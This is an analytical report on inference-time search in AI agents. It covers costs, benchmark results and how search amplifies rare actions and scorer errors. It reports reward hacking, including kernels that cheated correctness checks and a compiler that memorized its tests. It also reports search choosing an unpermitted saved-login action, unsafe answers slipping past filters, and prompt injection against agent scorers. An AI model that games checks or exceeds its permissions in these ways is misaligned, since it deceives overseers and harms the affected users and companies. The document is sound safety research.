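The first test used BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require evidence from several documents in a fixed collection. Li and colleagues trained three agents from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and ran each eight times on 150 questions. The ReAct baseline keeps its whole history in one context, while FoldAgent runs subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only their reports.

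| Agent | Correct, average attempt | Correct at least once in eight | Tokens generated per attempt | Retrieval calls per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 41.5% | 56.0% | 829 | 5.4 |
| FoldAgent | 42.8% | 55.3% | 1,990 | 12.8 |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 66.0% | 5,677 | 30.4 |

TreeFlex generated nearly seven times as many tokens as ReAct, so its 7.3-point lead is not a comparison at equal computation. When Li and colleagues let ReAct make five attempts and vote, it used 27.0 retrieval calls and reached 44.0%, still almost five points behind one TreeFlex attempt. Voting over eight ReAct attempts, which generate slightly more tokens than one TreeFlex attempt, gave 44.8%.

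A perfect checker would reverse this result, because at least one of the eight ReAct attempts was right on 56.0% of questions, compared with 48.8% for a single TreeFlex attempt. When someone can immediately recognize a correct answer, repeated ReAct attempts may therefore be the better use of a small budget. When each agent gets eight attempts, TreeFlex leads again but generates about seven times as many tokens.

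Repeating ReAct eight times helped less than one might expect because the attempts tended to find the same evidence. Together they opened an average of only 5.3 different documents per question. TreeFlex's advantage was concentrated in the harder questions. It answered 13.4% of the hardest group correctly, compared with 3.9% for ReAct, and the two scored nearly the same on the easiest group.

Learning to navigate doesn't seem to explain TreeFlex's lead. Before the task-specific training, TreeFlex scored 43.6%, 7.4 points more than ReAct's 36.2% with the same model, and training improved both agents by about the same amount. Giving ReAct a much longer context, with room for 254,000 tokens, didn't help much, and it reached 42.7%.

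#### Software

With the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and FoldAgent solved 43.3% after training. There was no ReAct baseline, and FoldAgent was a weak baseline. With FoldAgent's published prompt and no further training, the model started a branch in only two of 1,500 attempts, and 96% of the attempts ran out of context. Li and colleagues wrote a better prompt that told the model to split the work into small steps. With that prompt, FoldAgent solved 49.5% before training and 45.2% after. TreeFlex's lead over FoldAgent's best result, 49.5%, is 5.4 points instead of 11.6.

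An average TreeFlex attempt took 29.3 minutes, and an average trained FoldAgent attempt took 6.4. Three FoldAgent attempts would therefore take about 19 minutes, and at least one of three succeeded on 57.8% of the bugs. Picking a successful attempt would require a good selector, and Li and colleagues didn't test one on these tasks.

The trained agent also backtracked surprisingly little. Before training, TreeFlex returned to an earlier state in 43.0% of attempts and solved 51.1% of the bugs. After training, it returned in 12.2% of attempts and solved 54.9%. Most attempts after training therefore followed a single path with checkpoints. On these tasks, much of the benefit probably came from resuming with a manageable context and reviewing the proposed fix, rather than from exploring several branches.

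Each version of the agent comes from one training run, so some of the differences could be luck. Models much larger than 9 billion parameters may also handle a long history better, so they might not gain as much.

### Which current systems search

Research agents usually have published designs. Agent Alpha, MLEvolve and the original AIRA use explicit search, and Agent S3 chooses among parallel attempts. According to its published design, R1 generates its reasoning as one continuous response. DeepSeek separately reports results from voting over several answers.

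Commercial products are harder to classify because a provider could run several hidden attempts, or a tree search, within a single request and return only the chosen answer. A long delay could come from either of these or from a long chain of reasoning. Developers can also build repeated attempts around a model, as in Anthropic's example of parallel bug fixes, but that example doesn't establish what happens inside a single request.

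Too little is public about the leading closed models to say how many use explicit tree search, and a company that doesn't mention search may still use it. Safety evaluators should therefore allow for the possibility that an apparently single-pass agent already has some form of selection built in, and that the provider could change that selection without changing the model's weights.

### Cost and time per solved task

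Token counts alone can hide large differences in cost, because the proposer and the scorer may be models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the computation for a task as roughly

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}}+2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{verify}}.$$

*P* is a model's number of parameters and *T* is the number of tokens it processes. "Policy" refers to the proposer and "eval" to a scoring model. The factor of 2 comes from roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The last term covers other checks, such as running software tests. Wei and colleagues also recommend reporting tokens per solved task, because an accuracy figure doesn't include the tokens used on failures.

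The average compute per solved task is the average compute per attempt divided by the success rate. On VisualWebArena, Yu and colleagues' full agent used 9.3 times as many tokens as a single-pass attempt and solved 33.7% of tasks instead of 21.9%, so it used about six times as many tokens per solved task. The table applies the same calculation to TreeFlex. Its last column divides the extra compute by the extra successes to give the average extra compute for each additional solved task.

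| Comparison | Cost measure | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yu and colleagues' search vs single-pass | Tokens | 9.3× | 6.0× | 70 baseline attempts |
| TreeFlex vs ReAct, deep research | Generated tokens | 6.8× | 5.8× | 80 baseline attempts |
| TreeFlex vs FoldAgent, software | Minutes | 4.6× | 3.6× | 31 baseline attempts |

None of these searches lowered the average cost per success. They can still be worthwhile if the extra successes are valuable, because repeating the baseline 70 times might never solve those tasks, or might produce a solution that nobody can identify among the failed attempts. A company processing ordinary refunds would have little reason to pay that much for each additional success, but someone looking for a single serious flaw in a computer network might.

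A developer can use less compute by searching only when a task needs it. Wei and colleagues find that search helps little on short or easy tasks, on open-ended writing with no reliable check, and where checking uses most of the budget. For these cases they suggest simpler methods, such as choosing among a few complete answers.

Waiting time depends partly on how much of the work can run at once. Independent attempts can all start together, so eight of them can finish in the time the slowest one takes. In tree search, some steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and TreeFlex runs its segments one after another. Some of the work within a tree can still run in parallel. Agent Alpha tries sibling actions at the same time, and Tang and colleagues found that this made it 4.4 times faster.

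## How search brings out rare actions and errors in the score

Search can lead an agent to choose an action that its model rarely suggests, as in the refund example. One reason is that search generates many more candidates, so unlikely actions have more chances to appear. The search then picks the candidate with the highest score, which may be the best action or just one that the scorer overrates.

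### Rare actions

Suppose the proposer generates a certain action with probability *p* on each draw. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them miss the action with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Draws | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
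| 1,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

A single-pass agent would take the rarest of these actions about once in 1,000 decisions. A search that drew 1,000 candidates for a single decision would probably include that action among them.

A rare action has more chances to appear as draws add up over a search. With the settings that Koh and colleagues used on websites, an agent can expand 19 situations and draw 20 outputs in each, or 380 in total, before it commits to an action. An action with a probability of 0.001 on each draw has a 32% chance of appearing at least once.

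*p* varies a lot between tasks. An average of 0.001 could mean that the action has a probability of 0.1 in one task out of 100 and never appears in the other 99. A thousand draws on a randomly chosen task would produce the action only 1% of the time, not the 63% that the formula gives for the average. But on the one task where the action is possible, 20 draws would produce it 88% of the time. So the formula can greatly overestimate the chance of seeing the action on a typical task and greatly underestimate it on an unusual one.

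Earlier draws in a search can also affect later ones, since a reflection on a failed branch can make an action more or less likely. Suppose the first five draws fail, and a reflection raises an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 for the next 15. The chance that the action appears at least once in the 20 draws is then 14%, compared with 2% if its probability had stayed at 0.001.

The way the scaffold handles duplicates also affects whether rare actions become candidates. Keeping only the most frequent actions, as Koh and colleagues' agent does, tends to remove rare ones. Merging equivalent actions before counting can bring a rare action back, because five slightly different clicks on the same button then count as five votes for one action. Rejecting duplicates, as Tang and colleagues' agent does, favors rare actions more strongly. In the refund example, the saved login has a 5% chance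 per draw, so three ordinary draws include it 14% of the time. If the form, the supervisor and the login are the only options and the scaffold requires three different candidates, the login is always among them.

Tree search has a further advantage over repeated attempts when success requires several rare actions in a row. Suppose a plan has three steps, and the model generates the right action at each step 1% of the time. A hundred independent attempts, or 300 actions in total, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the plan at least once. A search could use the same 300 actions to draw 100 candidates at each step, keep the best one and continue from there. If the scorer always scored the right action highest, the search would have about a 25% chance of completing the plan. If the scorer could detect success only at the end, most of that advantage would disappear.

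This could help an agent find an unusual proof or an unusual way around a restriction. How often it helps with either has to be measured, because real scorers are much less reliable than the one in this example.

### How far search moves from the model's own preferences

An action that appears among the candidates still has to win. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out how AlphaZero's search balances the scores against the model's priors. They showed that the share of visits each action receives approximates the solution to

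$$\max_y\;\Big[\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)\;-\;\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y)\Big].$$

Here *y*(*a*) is the share of visits that goes to action *a*, *Q*(*a*) is the action's average score and *P*(*a*) is its prior. The sum is the average score the agent would get by choosing actions in those proportions. The other term is a penalty for departing from the priors. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

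$$\mathrm{KL}(P,y)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the visits match the priors exactly. The weight on the penalty is

$$\lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k+N},$$

where *N* is the number of simulations so far, *k* is the number of actions and *c* is the exploration constant in PUCT. Once *N* is much larger than *k*, the weight is roughly *c* divided by the square root of *N*. A hundred times as many simulations therefore reduce the penalty to about a tenth, and the scores increasingly determine the choice.

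The solution has a simple form:

$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha-Q(a)},$$

where *α* is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. The table applies this to the refund, with *c* set to 1 and the same priors and scores as before. It assumes that the search already knows all three scores.

| Simulations | Weight on the penalty | File the form | Ask a supervisor | Use the login |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
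| None (priors) | – | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.243 | 27% | 14% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.097 | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 4% | 2% | 94% |

In the earlier hand calculation, the search took much longer to reach the login because PUCT counted the login's score as zero until the search had tried it. Grill and colleagues consider this delay a weakness of AlphaZero. After a search finds a good action, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect this, and an action with a low prior may need many simulations to get even one visit. They changed the algorithm to act on the exact solution instead of the visit counts, and it performed better, especially with few simulations. For the refund agent, the same change would make the login the most likely choice as soon as the search had tried it once.

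The formula also shows a limit. If an action's prior is zero, its share of visits is zero at any budget.

Grill and colleagues found a similar result for UCT, with a different measure of distance and an equal prior for every action. The penalty in UCT therefore pulls the search toward trying all candidates equally.

### The winner looks better than it is

Scores also contain errors, and choosing the action with the highest score tends to select one whose score is too high. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the scorer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The highest score will be about 0.15 above the true value on average. With 100 actions the excess is about 0.25, and with 1,000 it is about 0.32. The agent gains nothing by choosing the top-scoring action, but its recorded score keeps rising as the search budget grows.

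Averaging several judgments reduces this effect. If the scorer judges each of the ten actions 20 times and the errors are independent, the winner looks only about 0.03 better than it is.

Usually some actions really are better than others, so a high score is partly deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the deserved part. If true quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions, the expected true quality of an action with score $\hat{x}$ is

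$$\mathbb{E}[X]+(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where *X* is the true quality and *Z* is the noise. If quality and noise vary equally, half of an action's apparent advantage is real. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth is real. More search still helps in both cases, although by less than the scores suggest.

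The situation is worse when some actions have noisier scores than others. If nine of ten equally good actions have scores with noise of 0.1 and the tenth has noise of 0.3, the tenth gets the highest score about 31% of the time, instead of the 10% it would get if all ten were equally noisy. An unusual action might well have a noisier score, because the scorer has probably learned from fewer similar examples. If so, search would favor unusual actions even when they are no better.

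Errors can also accumulate through backup, when the search passes scores up the tree. If the search keeps the maximum score found under each action and the scores have noise of 0.1, an action with 100 scored results below it looks about 0.1 better than an equally good action with only ten. Averaging the scores avoids this bias, although Tang and colleagues' desktop agent still did much better with the maximum.

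The refund scorer isn't noisy, but it doesn't account for whether the agent had permission. Averaging can't correct that omission, and a larger search budget makes the agent more likely to find an action that exploits it.

### When more selection lowers the true quality

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when selection against an imperfect scorer goes too far. Enough human judgments would have cost too much to collect, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preferences. A language model then generated many answers to each prompt, and one of the smaller reward models selected the answer it scored highest. This method, called best-of-*n*, uses independent attempts and no tree.

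As *n* grew, the small model's score for its favorite kept rising. The large model's score for the same answer rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They summarize the change in the large model's score as

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}},$$

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and *α* and *β* depend on the small reward model. They chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

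The true score peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*), and the gain falls to zero when *d* is twice that. But *d* grows very slowly with *n*. If the score peaked at ten answers, the gain would disappear at about 740; if it peaked at 100, the gain would disappear at about 5 million. Best-of-*n* with a reasonably good reward model can therefore sample many answers before it does worse than no selection.

The results improved smoothly with the size of the reward model and, above about 2,000 training comparisons, with the amount of data it was trained on. A larger language model gained less from selection, but the gap between the two scores was almost the same as for a smaller one. The decline must have come from answers with features that the small reward models systematically overrated. Random noise of the kind in the formula above can't explain it, because such noise never makes a higher score a sign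 of lower quality.

These experiments used GPT-3-era models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the basic design with a newer 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. It varies the amount of training data from 600 to 300,000 examples and finds that a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that amount fits the results well. On that curve, each further improvement in the scorer takes a much larger increase in data.

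The problem may be worse in tree search, where the scores also determine which branches the model continues. Wei and colleagues warn that search can exploit a scorer that is only weakly related to correctness, in which case extra rounds reduce accuracy. But Gao and colleagues' curve doesn't show how many simulations are safe in a tree search, because tree search uses its budget so differently from the method they studied.

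### Lucky validation scores

Research agents that write machine-learning programs have a similar problem. They choose between programs by testing them on validation data, but the goal is to perform well on separate test data. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) introduced the original AIRA agent, whose performance could decline when it searched for longer. If the agent had chosen its final program by test score instead of validation score, it would have won medals in 9 to 13 percentage points more of its runs.

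The obvious explanation is overfitting, where the agent gradually tailors its programs to the validation data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the successor agent, which uses evolutionary search. In one version, each program could use its own validation data and report its own score. In the other, the scaffold scored every program on the same data, hid the answers from the agent, and used a separate set to choose the final program. The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 competitions.

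| How programs got their scores | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-reported | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The agent gained nothing from the last 48 hours with self-reported scores, but kept improving with fixed and hidden scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether the additional set of data was necessary, and found that choosing the final program using the data from the search worked almost as well. It should have worked much worse if the agent had been memorizing that data.

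They conclude that the decline came from lucky scores. When each program uses a different sample of data, a mediocre program can get an easy sample, score highest, and become the starting point for later programs. When every program uses the same sample, an easy one raises all the scores together and barely changes the ranking. Bugs had a similar effect. One bug gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, which ended all further progress.

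This is encouraging, because better measurement can fix some of the failures of search. But the agents had only 72 hours, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out real overfitting with more computation. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an agent trains a model, gets a validation score, and uses it to decide what to try next. For a fixed list of 1,000 programs and 10,000 validation examples, a standard statistical bound puts every accuracy score within about 2.3 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. The bound no longer applies when earlier scores influence later programs, as they do in any search. In principle, the gap between the validation score and the true accuracy can then become large, although it often stays small in ordinary machine-learning research.

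### Faulty test programs

A program that checks answers has no random noise, but it can have bugs, and a search that tries enough candidates may find them. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. According to Import AI (2025), a user examined some of the kernels and found that they didn't work properly. The system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that in some cases let a kernel avoid the check for correct results.

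According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company acknowledged that combining evolutionary optimization with language models is powerful but can also find ways to trick the software that checks the results. A kernel that skips the computation is very fast, so if it passes the check, a search that rewards speed will keep it and build on it.

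Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., 2025) presented a more robust benchmark from Sakana. It tests kernels in more varied conditions and uses language models to help filter out incorrect ones.

Other developers have found many more loopholes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents whose kernels computed a result once, during the correctness check, and returned the saved copy during the timed run. Other kernels moved the work to a part of the system that the timer didn't cover. The countermeasures include running several checks with random inputs and clearing the processor's cache before each timed run. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a kernel that requests a block of memory and receives one that still contains the correct answer from the previous program. Its safeguards include inspecting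 the code before running it and separating the candidate from the reference answer. The developers also instruct the agents not to cheat, but don't rely on those instructions for enforcement.

A model can find an exploit by reasoning as well as by chance. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Many of this year's cases look deliberate. In one set of results it cites, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of the episodes. When the model can work out a loophole, *p* in the rare-action formula may be large, so a search would need few candidates to find it.

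#### Does tree search make it worse?

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared tree search with simpler methods on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

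The tree search was AIDE, which usually expands the program with the best visible score. A linear method always revised the latest program, and Autoresearch always revised the best one so far. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code as the coding agent, the pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible tests under all three methods. Of the three methods, tree search had the best hidden score with Codex but the largest gap between visible and hidden scores with OpenCode.

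More steps didn't close the gap either. The typical gap grew late in the run under tree search and the linear method, while Autoresearch's stayed flatter. The worst cases often got worse as the search continued. This fits the idea that agents keep adding fixes for individual tests without improving the underlying design.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, which clearly counts. But an agent could also honestly build features that fail to work together, and the measurement doesn't distinguish that from cheating. It does show that a nearly perfect visible score was poor evidence that a program worked, with or without tree search.

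There is also evidence that selecting on a score doesn't always produce more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold and selects new versions by a numerical grade. The rate of reward hacking fell from version to version on 38 kernel programming test cases that weren't used in the selection. The results don't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

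### Why a safety filter may not be enough

A safety filter can reject unsafe candidates before the scorer chooses among the rest, but even a filter that catches most of them can miss some when the search proposes many. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the refund agent's attempts to use the saved login. If the proposer finds 20 different ways to use it and the filter's mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. Mistakes on similar actions are probably related, which would lower that figure.

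*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this problem for independent attempts. It defines safety hacking as choosing an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. The filter's mistakes determine how many unsafe answers remain, and the scorer determines whether one of them is chosen.

For any score *t*, let $\Psi_A$ be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*. Let $\Psi_B$ be the same chance for an unsafe answer. The probability of choosing an unsafe answer from *N* draws is then at least

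$$(1-\Psi_A)^N-(1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N.$$

This is the probability that no safe answer scores above *t* and at least one unsafe answer does. If safe answers never score above *t* and 1% of draws are unsafe answers that do, this reduces to the rare-action formula. The chance of an unsafe choice is then at least 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. The chance can be this high even when the filter and the scorer are both very accurate on average, because only the highest scores affect the choice.

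Wachi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation. Each draw has a 39% chance of producing a safe answer that passes the filter, a 1% chance of an unsafe answer that passes, and a 60% chance of an answer that the filter rejects. The unsafe answers have lower true quality, but their scores are five times as noisy. With a single draw, 2.3% of the answers that pass are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, the method chooses an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time. Picking at random from the answers that pass doesn't produce this increase, so the increase comes from the scoring.

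The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to test whether a model gives harmful answers. One model acted as the filter, and a separate classifier decided which answers were really unsafe. They compared two reward models as the scorer.

| Scorer | Unsafe choices, 1 draw | Unsafe choices, 256 draws |
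|---|---:|---:|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

Both scorers chose from the same answers, screened by the same filter. In 1.6% of cases with 256 draws, no safe answer passed the filter, so either scorer had to choose an unsafe one. Nearly all the other unsafe choices happened because an unsafe answer outscored every safe one. This was more than twice as common with Beaver as with the other scorer. More draws therefore made one system less safe and the other safer, and nobody could have predicted which from the filter alone.

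The classifier can make mistakes too, so these percentages are only estimates of how often the answers were unsafe. They also leave out prompts for which no answer passed the filter, and there are fewer of those prompts as the number of draws grows. The comparison between the two scorers at 256 draws avoids that second problem.

Wachi and colleagues also tried limiting how far selection can move from the filtered answers. If a fraction *κ* of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, the probability of choosing an unsafe one is at most

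$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)},$$

where *C* measures how strongly the method concentrates on particular answers and equals 1 for a random pick. With *κ* at 1% and *C* at 2, the limit is about 11%, however many answers the model generates. Their method keeps *C* bounded by putting a penalty of fixed weight on concentration. AlphaZero's search also has a penalty for moving away from the model, but its weight shrinks toward zero as the budget grows, so it gives no comparable limit.

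The fixed penalty doesn't distinguish unsafe answers from safe ones, and it doesn't always help. With Skywork and 256 draws, it raised the rate of unsafe choices from 6.8% under ordinary selection to 8.7%, because it limited a scorer that was already good at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones.

The theory explicitly excludes tree search because it assumes the draws don't depend on earlier scores. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering generation toward high scores may amplify a filter's mistakes even more, but they didn't test this.

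### Search as a safety measure

Search can also make a system safer if the scorer rates safety. The system generates several continuations of an answer and keeps those that a safety model rates as least harmful. It can then return a safer answer that the model gives less often, instead of the unsafe one the model would normally give.

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on prompts combined with an attack that makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They used the open model Llama 3 8B, with a smaller safety model as the scorer. The attack succeeded least often against the simplest method, best-of-*n*, at about 50% of the time. With roughly the same computation, it succeeded about 70% of the time against beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

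The main reason seems to be that the tree methods call the safety model many times per answer, so they can generate fewer answers with the same computation. Giving beam search four options at each step instead of two reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 56%, but took 2.6 times as much computation. Looking further ahead in Monte Carlo tree search reduced the rate only from 91% to 88%. The test used only a tenth of the dataset, and the percentages are consistent with 32 prompts, so that drop would be a single prompt.

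Qiu and colleagues therefore trained a safety model that rates every possible next token in one call. Their search method, SAFFRON-1, uses this model to compare many continuations with little compute, and it resisted attacks considerably better than best-of-*n*. To keep the text sensible, the search considers only tokens that are fairly likely under the language model. This also limits how far the search can move toward strange outputs that the safety model might overrate.

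These experiments concern short pieces of text. An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable, and a model that rates the next token may not detect this. The experiments still show that search has no built-in tendency toward unsafe behavior. Search favors different behavior depending on what the scorer measures and where it makes errors.

### When the environment is hostile

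Other people may also cause a scorer's mistakes. Agents read web pages, and the people who write those pages can include content meant to make an agent do what they want instead of what its user asked for. If the scorer reads the same pages, that content can affect the scores as well as the candidate actions.

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on a searching agent in 200 tasks based on VisualWebArena. The agent was a GPT-4o version of Koh and colleagues' agent that considered up to three actions and looked one step ahead. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

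| Agent | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| No search | 31% |
| Search, with only the scorer compromised | 8% |
| Search, with only the proposer compromised | 26% |
| Search, with both compromised | 38% |

A sound scorer blocked some of the bad actions that the compromised proposer suggested. When the hostile content also reached the scorer, search made the agent more vulnerable than it was without search. Attacking the scorer alone sometimes worked too, because even with a sound proposer, the search occasionally included an action that happened to suit the attacker, and the compromised scorer rated it highly.

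Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent that made up to two attempts at each task, with a model reviewing the first. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% with a sound reviewer and rose to 36% with a compromised one. So the weakness can affect any agent that relies on a second model's judgment, even without tree search.

The differences from the agent without search are small enough that they could be chance. On 200 tasks, the drop from 31% to 26% is only ten tasks, and the rise to 38% is not much larger. The 12-point gap between a sound and a compromised scorer is less likely to be chance. The absolute rates are poor estimates of the rates in ordinary browsing, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks that an agent could already solve and started each one on a page with the hostile content. They also tested 2024 models, and newer ones may respond differently.

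For the refund agent, this means a separate scorer protects the company only if an attacker can't influence it. A scorer that checks the company's payment and permission records would be harder to mislead than one that reads the customer's message, even if both use the same language model.

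## How extra computation changes the harm a model could enable

Tests of dangerous capability usually produce a single score, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed. That score applies only to the budget and scaffold the testers chose. The same model might fail a task on a budget of one dollar and complete it on a budget of ten, so how dangerous it is depends on how much inference-time compute it is allowed. A capability curve shows this by plotting performance against compute.

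Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where a program can check whether an attack worked. The cyber tests below used long attempts, often several per task, but didn't use tree search. They clearly show that extra computation matters, but they don't measure how much an agent would gain from tree search.

### Cyber tests at different budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

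Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the curves had not levelled off. The operator needed no special skill to get this gain and only had to let the agent run for longer. The 59% seems to be a relative increase in completed steps. On the company network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million, it averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven models, averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, so 18 months of model development added about eight steps, compared with about six from ten times the computation.

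The industrial range was much harder. The most recent of the seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack on the company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each using up to 100 million tokens. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, someone who can pay for five has an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. This calculation fits a simulation better than a real company, which might notice the first failed attempt. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the agent for setting off alerts.

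In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of separate hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the agent's history to fit the model's context. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and no run cost more than $60.

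AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. As a formula,

$$\text{success rate}\approx a+b\,\log_2 T,$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, *a* is a constant and *b* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In that example *b* is about 5.4 points. A further 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, and a $60 run would become a $1,500 run. The formula has to fail eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

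The curve also differs between models. Until late 2025, many models levelled off early because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits. It also gives an example of a limit hiding an ability. On the six longest tasks in one test set, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on all six without the limit.

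More recent models have beaten a much better protected network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a larger budget is not always a substitute for a better model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

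The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the think tank RAND argue that tests now need human or AI defenders, because current agents can do more than simpler tests can measure.

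### What carries over to tree search

An agent that fails on one budget may succeed on a larger one, whether it uses the extra computation for longer reasoning, more attempts or more branches. The 59% figure doesn't carry over to tree search, however, because tree search could gain more or less than a long attempt, depending on its scorer.

Theory gives some reason to expect a curve of similar shape. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a random walk through a network of skills, and derives success rates and costs for single chains of reasoning, repeated attempts, and trees of partial solutions. The model reproduces the pattern of accuracy rising with the logarithm of computation, but the best method depends on the difficulty of the task and the capability of the language model. So even if tree search has the same kind of curve,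 its slope could be quite different.

Whether the environment can be reset probably matters more. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker analyzing a program on their own computer, who can start again as often as they like, from one facing a login page that locks after several failures. They apply this distinction to repeated attempts, but it matters for backtracking too. A test on a resettable range could therefore overstate what the agent would achieve against a real company, unless the attacker had a good copy to practice on.

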